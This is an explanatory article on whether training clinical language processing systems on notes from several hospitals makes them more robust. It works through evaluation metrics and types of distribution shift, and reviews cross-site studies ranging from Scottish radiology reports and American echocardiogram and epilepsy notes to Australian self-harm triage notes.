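# Does training on notes from several hospitals make clinical language processing more robust?

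## What does it mean for a clinical language system to generalise?

Clinical natural language processing (NLP) uses software to turn the free text of medical records into data that people can search, count and analyse. Hospitals keep diagnosis codes and laboratory values in structured fields, but doctors and nurses write much of what they know about a patient in prose. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* that about 80% of the data in electronic health records is outside the structured fields, in notes, reports and images.

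Many NLP systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and the examples usually come from one site. A site is a hospital, health system or health board whose staff write and store notes in their own way. A system generalises if it still works on notes from a site that supplied none of its examples. Training on notes from several sites is an obvious way to try to achieve this, but whether it works has to be tested, and it is rather easy to test badly.

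### Notes, and three things systems do with them

Kayira and colleagues define clinical notes as the narratives that care providers write during patient encounters, covering symptoms, investigations, diagnoses and treatment. Diagnostic reports, such as a radiologist's account of a scan, are a separate, more standardised kind of text and are usually easier to process. Research on moving systems between hospitals uses both.

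Clinical notes can be full of abbreviations and misspellings. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, give an example in the style of an Australian emergency department's triage notes, which begins "Taken 20x5mg diaz. O/A GSC 15, drowsy but tearfull." A reader has to know that "diaz" is diazepam and that "GSC" is a slip for GCS, the Glasgow Coma Scale of consciousness. A program has to learn these meanings, or somebody has to write rules for them.

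One common task is to find the phrases in a note that name a disease, a drug or a symptom, which researchers call named entity recognition. Systems often also link these phrases to qualifiers such as "old" or "no evidence of", and the wider task is called information extraction. Another task is to assign a whole document to a category, such as self-harm or not. The same text can carry both kinds of label. In the brain scan reports in *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026), "ischaemic stroke" and "old" are marked phrases, and "ischaemic stroke, cortical, old" is a label for the whole report.

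The two tasks are fragile in different ways. A phrase marker has to find the exact words, so an unfamiliar abbreviation can make it miss a phrase. A document classifier can rely on any word that correlates with the right label, including words that do so only at the hospital that supplied the training notes. The effect of a change in language also depends on the system's design. *Exploring subdomain variation in biomedical language* gives the example of a classifier that treats a document as a bag of words, which is affected by changes in vocabulary but not in sentence structure, whereas a parser that relies on particular words is sensitive to both.

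De-identification, the third task, means finding and removing names, dates and other identifying details. It is technically a form of phrase marking, but a missed name exposes a patient, whereas a needlessly deleted word does little harm. In *MIMIC-IV-Note*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) therefore ran two systems over their notes, one built mainly on rules and one a neural network, and deleted whatever either flagged.

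Few studies address de-identification. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (Bazoge, Morin and colleagues, 2023) found it in only 2 of 194 studies, compared with 112 on information extraction and 51 on classification, mostly of patients by condition. It matters in practice because hospitals rarely release notes for the other two tasks until the notes have been de-identified.

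### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 1,000 triage notes include 50 that describe self-harm. A system flags 40 notes, and 30 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of its findings that are right, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that it found, 30 out of 50, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

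The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system can't score well by neglecting one of them. A system that flagged all 1,000 notes would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.53, while F1 would be below 0.10. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide when the condition is rare, because a system that flagged none of the notes would be right 95% of the time.

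F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but some uses need one more than the other. Rozova and colleagues want near-perfect performance before anyone relies on their system for individual patients. For tracking self-harm across a population, they ask only that precision and recall balance, since missed cases and false alarms then roughly cancel in the total. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off at every threshold a user might set for raising a flag, whereas F1 describes only one threshold.

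### How often one site supplies all the notes

In *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, Spasic and Nenadic (2020) reviewed 110 studies published between January 2015 and August 2018. Most used only notes from their authors' own institutions. Nine studies used notes from two institutions, three used notes from three, and four used notes from more, up to 28. Another nine used notes from the Veterans Health Administration, an American system that could be counted as many hospitals or as a single site, because its more than 1,200 facilities share a record platform.

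That count predates the widespread use of pretrained language models on clinical text, but single-institution data has remained common. Kayira and colleagues reviewed 226 studies of cancer notes published up to March 2024 and found that 161, or 71%, used documents from a single institution. Another 62 used several institutions in one country, and none used documents from more than one country. Only 21 studies tested their systems on an external corpus, or collection of texts. Evidently, many studies that had notes from several hospitals did not test their systems at an unseen one.

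Other specialties vary in how often their studies use more than one site. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026) covers 101 studies up to December 2025, and 24 of them used records from the same London mental health trust. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* covers 28 studies of radiology reports. Most used a single centre, and only a minority included external validation. Gastroenterology looks better, with 35 of the 53 studies in *A foundation systematic review of natural language processing applied to gastroenterology* classed as "multisite or registry" and 18 using one centre. Some of that difference may arise because the first category combines registries, which gather records from many places, with studies designed to compare hospitals.

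### Why it is usually one

Privacy is the first obstacle. Notes are full of identifying detail, and even a corpus intended for sharing can require ethics approval, a legal agreement and training for every user. Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020), in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language*, describe several cases in which institutions became reluctant to share data and the organisers of research competitions had to withdraw datasets. They also reviewed more than 60 recent papers on domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that adapts models trained on one kind of data to another. Fifteen dealt with clinical text, and one mentioned the restrictions on sharing it.

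Labelling is the other major burden. Rozova and colleagues estimate that annotating and auditing 1,000 triage notes takes up to 20 person-hours. At that rate, labelling their own dataset of more than a million notes from two hospitals would have taken roughly 20,000 hours, even though each note is only a few lines long. Few teams have that much staff time. One of the studies in Spasic and Nenadic's review used 2,159 of the 24 million documents available. The median training set in the cancer review was 838 documents. Labels also tend to serve a single task, so adding a second hospital's notes usually requires another round of labelling, even when the hospital is willing to share them.

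MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a family of databases that researchers anywhere can use for free after completing a training course and signing an agreement. All of its patients come from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The third version, MIMIC-III, holds the records of about 46,000 critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, according to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*. MIMIC-IV-Note, the more recent text collection, has 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports.

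MIMIC's convenience draws many researchers to it. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,150 publications from 2021 to 2024 on the fourth version alone. For example, a French team had trained a language model on more than 300,000 emergency notes from one French hospital, but legal and privacy limits kept them from adding a second hospital. Their next study, *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), was on training across institutions, and they simulated the institutions with MIMIC notes from Boston.

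Open data let teams compare their systems on identical notes. But a researcher who uses them to avoid depending on a local hospital's habits often ends up depending on those of Boston hospitals. MIMIC's notes come from a Boston hospital, and many of the public alternatives also include Boston notes. Spasic and Nenadic list seven datasets from the field's research competitions between 2010 and 2016, and six include notes from Boston hospitals. *Clinical Document Metadata Extraction* (2026) reviews 67 papers on identifying such things as a note's type or sections. The public corpora used most in those papers were again the competition datasets and MIMIC-III, while 26 papers relied on proprietary data alone.

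### Three ways for hospitals to differ

Statistical learning assumes that the data a system is used on follow the same distribution as the data it was trained on. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers performance. If *x* is the text of a note, *y* is its correct label and P denotes probability, the kinds of shift correspond to changes in different parts of the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*).

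A shift in wording is a change in P(*x*), which statisticians call covariate shift. One emergency department writes "diaz" where another writes "Valium". *Performance Improvement of a Natural Language Processing Tool for Extracting Patient Narratives*, which used Japanese pharmacists' records of what patients told them, predicts that dialect will also make descriptions differ between facilities.

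A shift in label frequency is a change in P(*y*) with no change in what the notes for each label look like. Self-harm accounts for 1.4% of presentations at Rozova and colleagues' metropolitan hospital in Melbourne and 1.7% at their regional one. Such a shift alters a system's scores even if the system behaves identically. If the system from the worked example is used at a hospital where 25 notes in 1,000 describe self-harm, half the earlier rate, it still catches 60% of the cases (now 15) and still raises a false alarm on about 1% of the other notes (about 10). Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.60.

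The third kind, concept shift, is a change in what a phrase implies, or P(*y*|*x*). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays, where a patchy ground-glass opacity that once suggested bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. Between hospitals, the cause can be as mundane as a note template. For example, "social work consulted" might appear in one hospital's notes only when staff have found a housing problem, while another hospital's template inserts it for every admission. The phrase would then be evidence of a housing problem only at the first hospital.

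These differences need different repairs. A team can detect a shift in wording by comparing unlabelled notes, and can often reduce it by expanding abbreviations and correcting spelling. Label frequency is harder to observe directly, but *MLHOps* (2023) describes methods that detect a change in it from a model's own predictions, if nothing else has changed. A change only in what the text implies leaves the text itself unchanged, so detecting it requires labelled notes from the new hospital. Hospitals seldom differ in only one of these respects. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping the standard assumption that the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor may affect both the inputs and the outcome.

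Training on more sites should help most with differences in wording, because each site brings its own vocabulary. It is less clear how a model can handle a phrase that means different things at two hospitals. Pooling sites with unequal label rates can also introduce confounding by provenance, in which a model uses signs of a note's origin as a clue to its label. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) addresses this problem.

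### Which comparison answers which question

Papers on this subject use similar names for several kinds of score. Here, A and B are hospitals that supply training notes (source sites), and C is the hospital where someone wants to use the system (the target site).

| Training notes | Test notes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | How well the system learned its own hospital (internal validation) |
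| A | C | How well one hospital's system works elsewhere (external validation) |
| A and B | C | How well a multi-site system works at a hospital it has never seen |
| A, B and C | C | How well a multi-site system works at a hospital that helped to train it |
| C | C | How well the target does with its own notes alone |

In every row, the test notes are not in the training data. The rows differ in whether that data includes other notes from the same hospital.

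Most studies report only the first row of the table. The second row shows whether a system works at another hospital, and Rozova and colleagues tested this on a large scale. Their model, trained on the Melbourne hospital's notes from 2012 to 2017, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.84 both on held-out notes from those years and on notes from the following four years. At the regional hospital it scored 0.78. Self-harm was slightly more common there, which tends to raise this measure, so rarer cases don't explain the lower score. But the regional notes could be harder for any system to classify. Checking this requires the last row of the table, a model trained on the regional hospital's own notes. If that model also scored 0.78, training at a different hospital would explain very little of the drop.

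Neither of those comparisons involves multi-site training. To learn whether a second source makes a system more robust, one has to compare a model trained on A and B with one trained on A alone, testing both at C. If B's notes happen to be written much like C's, adding B will seem to show the benefit of variety, even though training on B alone would have done as well or better. The pooled model therefore ought to beat the best single-site model, not just the single-site average.

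A hospital that already has labelled notes may instead ask whether outside notes add anything to its own. Answering this requires comparing the fourth row with the fifth. The two questions are easy to confuse because "multi-centre validation" can refer to either. In *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury*, it means merging MIMIC with a local hospital's records, then training and testing on the merged data. Adding the local records made the model considerably better on local patients and slightly worse on MIMIC's. This result is useful to the local hospital, but it doesn't show how well the model would work at a third one.

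Even the right pair of rows can mislead if the training sets differ in size. Suppose a team trains one model on 1,000 notes from A and another on 1,000 from A plus 1,000 from B, and the second does better at C. The improvement could come from adding a second hospital or from doubling the number of notes. Spasic and Nenadic describe performance as strongly correlated with the amount of training data, so the second model would probably have done somewhat better even if the extra 1,000 notes had also come from A. To isolate the effect of variety, the team has to hold the total fixed and compare training on 1,000 notes from A with training on 500 from each hospital.

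The fixed-total experiment matches the choice a team faces when it has to label its own notes, as it usually does. With 20 person-hours, a team can label about 1,000 triage notes, and it must decide whether to take them all from one hospital or some from each. The experiment is artificial for a team that already has labels, since nobody who obtains a second hospital's notes throws away half of the first's. That team needs the unequal comparison to decide whether to pool.

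When the condition is rare, a careful study matches the number of positive examples as well as the number of notes. At the two Australian hospitals' rates, 1,000 notes from one would contain about 14 cases of self-harm and 1,000 from the other about 17, and a classifier may learn more from those cases than from all the other notes.

None of these experiments is possible with a corpus from a single source. Laparra and colleagues recommend building every annotated clinical corpus from at least two different data distributions, and they would accept two departments of one hospital if data from two institutions are not available.

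## How much accuracy is lost when a system moves to another hospital?

Reported losses range from none to complete failure on particular items. Even a large test at several sites, such as GS-BrainText, can be hard to interpret. Alex and colleagues assembled its 2,431 labelled brain scan reports from five of Scotland's health boards, the regional bodies that run the country's National Health Service (NHS). The patients had all volunteered for Generation Scotland, a population study. The labels record which of 24 findings each report describes, such as atrophy (shrinkage of the brain) or an old stroke deep in the brain.

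### One rule-based system at five health boards

Alex and colleagues used the reports to test EdIE-R (Edinburgh Information Extraction for Radiology), a rule-based system, which means that people wrote its rules and it learned nothing from examples. Wheater, Mair and colleagues (2019) describe its development in *A validated natural language processing algorithm for brain imaging phenotypes*. They began with reports on stroke patients in Lothian and wrote rules and two dictionaries with about 400 entries in total. They then tried EdIE-R on reports from Tayside, added missing terms, and extended the rules to cover phrases such as "Exclude subdural bleed", which mentions a bleed without reporting one. Two of the five boards had therefore already contributed to the system.

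Alex and colleagues give their scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The rates per 100 reports are calculated from their scores and label counts.

| Health board | Used to build EdIE-R | Reports | Findings per 100 reports | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong or missed labels per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fife | No | 108 | 99 | 98.13 | 98.13 | 98.13 | 4 |
| Lothian | Yes | 143 | 85 | 94.44 | 98.35 | 96.36 | 6 |
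| Grampian | No | 521 | 97 | 87.12 | 91.27 | 89.15 | 21 |
| Greater Glasgow and Clyde | No | 1,009 | 80 | 82.18 | 92.45 | 87.01 | 22 |
| Tayside | Yes | 650 | 29 | 80.09 | 93.16 | 86.13 | 9 |

Alex and colleagues conclude from the 12-point range in F1 that training on one institution's data leaves a system unprepared for the variation at other sites. Their experiment can't establish this, because testing it would take at least two trained models, one from a single board and one from several. They ran neither, only a rule-based system that drew on two boards. The scores don't rise with familiarity either, since the system scored highest on Fife, which contributed nothing to the rules, and lowest on Tayside, which helped to refine them.

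Tayside came last partly because its reports contained far fewer findings than those of the other boards, which by itself lowers precision. If Tayside's reports had contained findings as often as Grampian's, and EdIE-R had kept the same recall and the same rate of false alarms per report, its F1 in Tayside would have been about 93.

Errors per report give a different ranking. EdIE-R made more than twice as many errors per report in Grampian and in Greater Glasgow and Clyde as in Tayside, which fits the idea that familiarity helps. But Tayside's reports contain fewer findings, so the system had fewer chances to miss one, and this measure makes its performance there look better than it was. Recall, which doesn't depend on how common the findings are, was only 0.7 points higher in Tayside than in Greater Glasgow and Clyde, and 1.9 points higher than in Grampian.

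Fife's first place also depends on only a few errors. EdIE-R missed two findings there and wrongly reported two others. Five more misses would have put Fife behind Lothian. The two most common findings, small vessel disease and atrophy, made up a similar share of the labels at every board (52% to 58%), so they don't explain the ranking. Rarer findings may have affected it. For example, Fife's reports mentioned no metastases, and more than a third of the metastases that EdIE-R reported across the whole dataset were wrong.

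The way the reports were labelled may also have affected the scores. To save time, the annotators corrected EdIE-R's output instead of starting from blank reports, and Alex and colleagues acknowledge that findings the system missed may be under-represented as a result. In Fife, pairs of annotators agreed with each other at F1 scores of 84 to 91, yet EdIE-R scored 98 against the final labels. Its output may have influenced those labels, or the final labels may have been better than any one annotator's, since the agreement figures leave out the most senior member of the team. Two or more people labelled every report from Fife and Lothian, the two boards with the highest scores, but only about a tenth of the reports elsewhere, so some of the difference between boards could be due to label quality.

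Three of the boards may not have been new to the system. According to *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, researchers later adapted EdIE-R to Generation Scotland data from other parts of the country. If the tested version included those changes, the test was less external than it looks.

Age made a slightly larger difference than geography. EdIE-R's F1 was 77.60 for patients under 50, 86.62 for those aged 50 to 69 and 91.70 for older patients. Radiologists write more tentatively about younger patients, in phrases such as "this may possibly be an ischaemic infarct", because they don't expect to see strokes in them. EdIE-R would probably have scored lower on reports from a board with younger patients, even if the radiologists there wrote as Lothian's do.

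### Trained models on Scottish reports

Some of the same researchers had already trained a neural network to mark phrases, using 364 of the Lothian stroke reports (Gorinski, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Named Entity Recognition for Electronic Health Records*). Its F1 was 89 on other Lothian reports, 79 on reports from Tayside, and 75 on a second Tayside set that the team had chosen by keyword to include more of the rarer findings.

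A loss of 10 to 14 points is substantial, and it supports Alex and colleagues' conclusion better than their own experiment does. Some of the loss comes from the choice of patients, though. The Lothian reports described people with a confirmed or suspected stroke, while Tayside's came from routine scans. The Lothian training reports never mentioned glioma, a type of brain tumour, so the network had no examples of it to learn from.

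When Gorinski and colleagues added 1,430 Tayside reports to the training data, F1 rose to 85 and 80 on the two Tayside sets and fell to 86 in Lothian. This measures the value of local examples, but not how well a model trained on the combined data would do at a third health board. The team also didn't train a network on Tayside's reports alone, so part of the remaining gap may exist only because those reports are harder.

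Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, ran four finished tools on CT scan reports from Generation Scotland without modifying any of them. One was EdIE-R. Another, Sem-EHR, looks for terms from a large medical vocabulary and then applies rules. Its developers worked mainly with London records and later extended it with Scottish ones. ESPRESSO is a set of rules from several American hospitals. ALARM+ is a neural network that its developers trained on the reports of stroke patients in Greater Glasgow and Clyde, along with some synthetic text. The four tools use different labels, so Casey and colleagues compared them on three findings they could match up. These are the F1 scores for ischaemic stroke, the kind that a blocked artery causes:

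| Tool | Tayside and Fife | Lothian | Greater Glasgow and Clyde | Grampian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdIE-R | 100 | 100 | 89 | 91 |
| Sem-EHR | 77 | 42 | 67 | 63 |
| ESPRESSO | 76 | 73 | 75 | 82 |
| ALARM+ | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

ALARM+ scored 88 at the board that supplied its training reports and almost the same everywhere else, which counts against the view that single-site training leaves a system unprepared for other hospitals. EdIE-R scored about ten points lower outside the boards its rules were based on, but it still scored at least as high as ALARM+ at every board. ESPRESSO was developed across several hospitals, yet its accuracy was no steadier than ALARM+'s.

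ALARM+ was less consistent on the other two findings. For small vessel disease, its F1 was 91 on its home data and 83 in Tayside and Fife. For atrophy, it was 93 on its home data, 81 in Lothian and 96 in Tayside and Fife. Lothian supplied only 70 of these reports, and Casey and colleagues warn that scores for single boards have wide uncertainty. Age again affected some tools' scores more than location did. Sem-EHR's F1 for small vessel disease was 8 in patients under 50 and 88 in those over 70.

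EdIE-R was near-perfect on small vessel disease and atrophy in both Tayside and Fife, scoring 99 and 98 in Tayside. Its low overall score of 86 in Tayside comes from Alex and colleagues' test, which covers all 24 findings, with finer distinctions between types of stroke, and includes MRI reports. Most of the errors must be in that harder material.

Part of what looks like a loss of accuracy is disagreement about definitions. ALARM+'s developers had counted phrases such as "ischaemic change" as stroke, whereas Casey and colleagues' annotators counted them as small vessel disease. The annotators followed the scheme that EdIE-R's developers had devised alongside the system, which gave EdIE-R an advantage. For a separate group of elderly patients in Fife, Casey and colleagues also compared the tools with an expert's reading of the scans. EdIE-R had the highest F1 for stroke against the report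 labels, at 93 or more, while Sem-EHR scored 74. Against the scan readings, Sem-EHR still scored 74, but ALARM+ scored 68 and EdIE-R only 66. Radiologists often leave old strokes out of a report, so no tool that reads only reports could have matched the scan readings very well. But the change in order shows how much a ranking can depend on who wrote the labelling rules.

### Epilepsy notes from Pennsylvania to Michigan

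American studies have tested moves between institutions that have less in common than two Scottish health boards. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) studied models they had trained on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to decide whether a patient was free of seizures, still having them, or impossible to classify from the note. The other two were to find the words that gave the frequency of seizures and the date of the last one.

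On 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan, the system's agreement with a human reader on whether patients were seizure-free was 12 percentage points lower than at its original hospital. Agreement fell only slightly on the text-finding tasks, from 90% to 89% for seizure frequency and from 88% to 87% for the date of the last seizure.

Xie and colleagues did have to adapt one step first. Michigan's notes often lacked the headings that the software used to find the patient's recent history, so they had it search for other phrases, such as "the patient was last seen". Even then, only 85% of the selected passages contained all the right information, so wrong answers on the rest may have come from the selection step rather than the language model. The evidence from Michigan is also limited. One reviewer judged the output of a single run of the models, and a figure based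 on only 100 notes could easily be off by several points in either direction.

The models lost more accuracy on notes from other specialties within Pennsylvania than on notes from Michigan. Agreement on seizure freedom fell by 17 points on notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy, and by another 12 on notes by other clinicians. On the two text-finding tasks, F1 fell by at least 11 points when the note contained an answer, but accuracy in identifying notes without an answer was the same in every specialty.

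To find the reason, Xie and colleagues measured how closely each Pennsylvania note resembled the training notes. Success at finding text correlated mostly with the similarity of the sentence that held the answer, while success at classifying seizure freedom correlated mostly with the similarity of the surrounding text. An epilepsy specialist's note is largely about epilepsy, while a cardiologist's may mention seizures once in a note about the heart. This would explain why the classifier's accuracy fell most outside the specialty, though the team didn't repeat the analysis on Michigan's notes.

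### Echocardiogram reports at four sites

The sharpest failures come from a task that ought to be easy. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the report on it consists largely of standard measurements. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had developed a rule-based system called EchoExtractor to collect 27 kinds of item from such reports. Adekkanattu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Portability of an NLP System for Processing Echocardiograms*, installed it at three academic medical centres without changing anything. They also ran it on reports from MIMIC-III, the public database from Boston. They assessed 24 of the items, and a selection shows how uneven the F1 scores were:

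| Item | Weill Cornell | Mayo Clinic | Northwestern | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the left atrium | 99 | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| Leaking of the aortic valve | 98 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Ejection fraction (share of blood pumped out per beat) | 99 | 71 | 99 | 95 |
| Narrowing of the aortic valve | 94 | 49 | 96 | 90 |
| Width of the left ventricle when full | 100 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| E/e′ ratio (a measure of how the heart fills) | 0 | 33 | 97 | 100 |

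An average over these items would mean very little. At Mayo, the system's precision for ejection fraction was 99 but its recall was 55, and about half of the misses occurred because Mayo's reports put a semicolon where the rules expected a colon, as in "ejection fraction; 65 %". The stock phrase "sclerosis without stenosis" accounted for nearly half of Mayo's misses on aortic valve narrowing. Weill Cornell's reports printed the normal range beside each measurement, and when the measurement was blank, EchoExtractor recorded the range as the patient's result. This happened in 94% of reports for mitral valve area.

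A few of the zeros may be based on a small number of reports, because some sites rarely recorded certain items. The system also made errors at the VA, where the team had reported an average F1 of 84 on echocardiogram documents. But Adekkanattu and colleagues judged overall performance to be lower at all three centres than in the VA's own tests.

EchoExtractor's developers worked from documents by many clinicians at thousands of points of care within the VA, but that variety was not enough to make the system robust elsewhere. The VA's facilities share a record platform, and even a large group of authors using the same platform may never produce a layout like Mayo's or Weill Cornell's.

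### Two systems that kept their accuracy

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, report no loss of accuracy. They trained a language model on surgeons' notes from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus to fill in a national registry of heart operations. For common procedures, its F1 was 89 on the main campus, 92 at Fairview Hospital and 89 at Hillcrest Hospital, both in the same health system.

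The two smaller hospitals did proportionally more coronary bypass operations than the main campus (nearly half of their cases, compared with 35%), and some of their surgeons worked only at those sites. But all three hospitals filled in the same registry under the same definitions, so the labels meant the same thing at each.

The comparison also leaves out the harder items. It covers only common registry items, meaning those that applied to at least 5% of operations, and 58 of the 94 items fell below that threshold. Over all 94, the model's average F1 on the main campus was only about 46. Lee and colleagues didn't test the rare items at the other hospitals because there were too few examples. Their result is good evidence that a model can perform well at a sister hospital on items it has learned well, but it doesn't show how the model would do there on items it had barely learned.

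The second success involved a longer move, from Indiana to Florida. Researchers had built a rule-based system in Indiana to find signs of financial insecurity and unstable housing in clinical notes. Magoc, Allen and colleagues applied it to more than six million Florida notes (*Generalizability and portability of natural language processing system*, 2023). This looks like a harder test than heart surgery because social problems have no standard vocabulary. For instance, a note may name a local homeless shelter without saying that it is a shelter (Regenstrief Institute, *Natural language processing to extract social risk factors influencing health*, 2023). The team therefore adjusted the rules to Florida's wording and note templates. After that, accuracy, precision, recall and specificity (the share of notes without the problem that the system correctly leaves unflagged) were all above 87%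 for both problems.

Unless Magoc and colleagues weighted their sample to allow for the much larger number of unflagged notes, their published recall is a poor measure of how many notes the system missed. The system flagged about 13,000 notes for financial insecurity and left six million unflagged. The researchers checked a tenth of the flagged notes and an equal number of unflagged ones. Suppose that 90% of the 1,300 flagged notes were right, and that 13 of the 1,300 unflagged notes, or 1%, also described financial trouble. Recall within the sample would be 1,170 out of 1,183, or 99%. But 1% of all the unflagged notes is 60,000 missed notes, against 11,700 correctly found, so recall over the whole collection would be about 16%. Precision doesn't have this problem, because the flagged notes in the sample represent all the flagged notes.

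### Why some systems travel better than others

Part of each loss may be unrelated to the move, since none of these teams, nor Rozova and colleagues in their self-harm study, built a comparable system from the target site's notes alone. The studies still allow some comparison of the likely explanations.

A shared health system seems to help less than the Cleveland result suggests. Scotland's health boards all belong to one national service, yet EdIE-R's score for stroke fell by about ten points outside the boards used to develop its rules. In Pennsylvania, the models lost more accuracy when moved between departments of one institution than when moved to Michigan. Besides a health system, the Cleveland hospitals shared one kind of document and one set of label definitions.

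A narrow vocabulary doesn't prevent the loss either. Echocardiogram reports are among the narrowest medical texts, yet EchoExtractor failed on some items because of layout and punctuation. Rules that rely on a measurement being in a certain position are especially prone to such failures. Learned models may tolerate these differences better, as ALARM+'s steady scores for stroke suggest, but none of these studies ran a rule-based and a learned system on the same echocardiograms. The large language model in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* also scored slightly lower on outside reports, so using a newer kind of model doesn't always eliminate the loss.

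The choice of target explains more of the variation in accuracy loss. Systems tended to keep their accuracy on common findings that clinicians state outright, such as atrophy, the size of the left atrium or the date of a last seizure. They lost more when the answer required judging the whole note, as in deciding whether a patient is seizure-free. A study that tests only common procedures, like the one by Lee and colleagues, will therefore tend to report a smaller loss than one that covers everything a hospital wants to know.

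Local adjustment probably matters as much, and it makes the published losses hard to compare. The Florida team changed its rules before measuring accuracy, and the Michigan test followed a change to the selection step. Adekkanattu and colleagues and Casey and colleagues deliberately changed nothing. A score after adjustment shows what a hospital can achieve with some work, while a score without it shows the risk of using a system without checking it. The two scores can differ greatly even when the adjustment is small. A programmer could make EchoExtractor accept a semicolon in minutes, but only after somebody at Mayo had compared its output with the reports and found nearly half of the ejection fractions missing.

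## What varies between hospitals that one hospital's notes do not show?

The semicolons in Mayo's echocardiogram reports were easy to deal with once somebody had noticed them, but other differences between hospitals are harder to see. Researchers usually find them by comparing notes from two sites directly. *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research* (Fu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) compares brain scan reports from the Mayo Clinic and Tufts Medical Center in Boston, and sorts the differences into four kinds. Institutional variation is a difference in the patients or in how staff treat them. Record-system variation comes from the software that stores the notes and from how researchers extract data from it. Documentation variation is a difference in how clinicians write. Process variation arises in the research itself, when teams select notes differently or label them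 under different rules.

Multi-site training can help more with some of these differences than with others. For example, a model can learn a new abbreviation from a second hospital's notes, but it can't learn a fact that nobody wrote down.

### Self-harm notes from Melbourne and Latrobe

The most detailed comparison of wording uses the two Australian emergency departments where Rozova and colleagues tested their self-harm system. Royal Melbourne Hospital serves about 550,000 people in 137 square kilometres of the city, while Latrobe Regional Health serves 300,000 people across 42,000 square kilometres of rural Victoria. The group's earlier model, from 2022, lost about as much performance as the newer one when moved from Royal Melbourne to Latrobe. Its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

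*Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) compared 399,111 notes from Melbourne with 171,170 from Latrobe, all written between 2012 and 2017. Experts in suicide prevention had labelled every note. About 5,600 of the Melbourne notes and 2,900 of the Latrobe notes were positive, based on each hospital's rate of self-harm.

The team first calculated an average word profile for each hospital. Each word in a note gets a weight, known as TF-IDF, which rises with the word's frequency in that note and falls with the number of notes that contain it. A word that appears in nearly every note therefore counts for little. Averaging the weights over all of a hospital's notes gives one long list of numbers, and cosine similarity compares the two hospitals' lists, *a* and *b*:

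similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if both hospitals use words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation for pairs and triples of neighbouring words. They also listed the terms that predicted self-harm at each hospital. Each listed term had a clear statistical association with self-harm and ranked in the top 5% for usefulness to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

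| | Single words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the average profiles | 0.822 | 0.628 | 0.473 |
| Predictive terms in Melbourne | 472 | 701 | 637 |
| Predictive terms at Latrobe | 365 | 460 | 426 |
| Predictive at both | 213 | 156 | 136 |

Of the single words that predicted self-harm at Latrobe, 58% also did so in Melbourne, compared with only 32% of three-word sequences. Some of this gap arises because changing one word in a sentence changes up to three of these sequences. The similarity scores also lack a baseline. Comparing Melbourne's notes from 2012 and 2017 would have shown how much wording changes within one hospital. It may change quite a lot. When the team made a separate list for each year, only 20 single words, nine pairs and two three-word sequences were predictive at both hospitals every year, although a single year also has fewer cases to learn from.

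The two hospitals share predictable terms, such as "od" (overdose), "tablets", "suicidal", "self inflicted" and "with razor blade". Melbourne's list also has "social stressors", "recent relationship breakdown" and "bpd" (borderline personality disorder). Latrobe's list has "biba" (brought in by ambulance), "alleged overdose" and "under section 351" (the power of police in Victoria to apprehend a person under the state's mental health law).

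A term can be missing from one hospital's list even though its staff write it. "Bandaged" and "under section 351" are only on Latrobe's list, but "bandaged" and "351" are both typical of a group of Melbourne notes about psychosis. "Paracetamol" was predictive in most years in Melbourne but in no year at Latrobe. Latrobe's staff may prefer a brand name, which would be a difference in wording, or they may mention the drug just as often for patients with a fever, which would be a difference in what the word implies. Sample size may matter too, because a weak association is easier to detect among Melbourne's 5,600 cases than among Latrobe's 2,900.

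Chen and colleagues then used a language model to group the self-harm notes by meaning. This produced 74 groups in Melbourne and 30 at Latrobe, most of them about overdoses of particular drugs. Every Latrobe group had a close match in Melbourne, but ten Melbourne groups, including one about hanging, had no match at Latrobe. The groups' typical words overlapped much less than their meanings. The team concludes that the two hospitals see broadly the same kinds of self-harm but describe them in different words.

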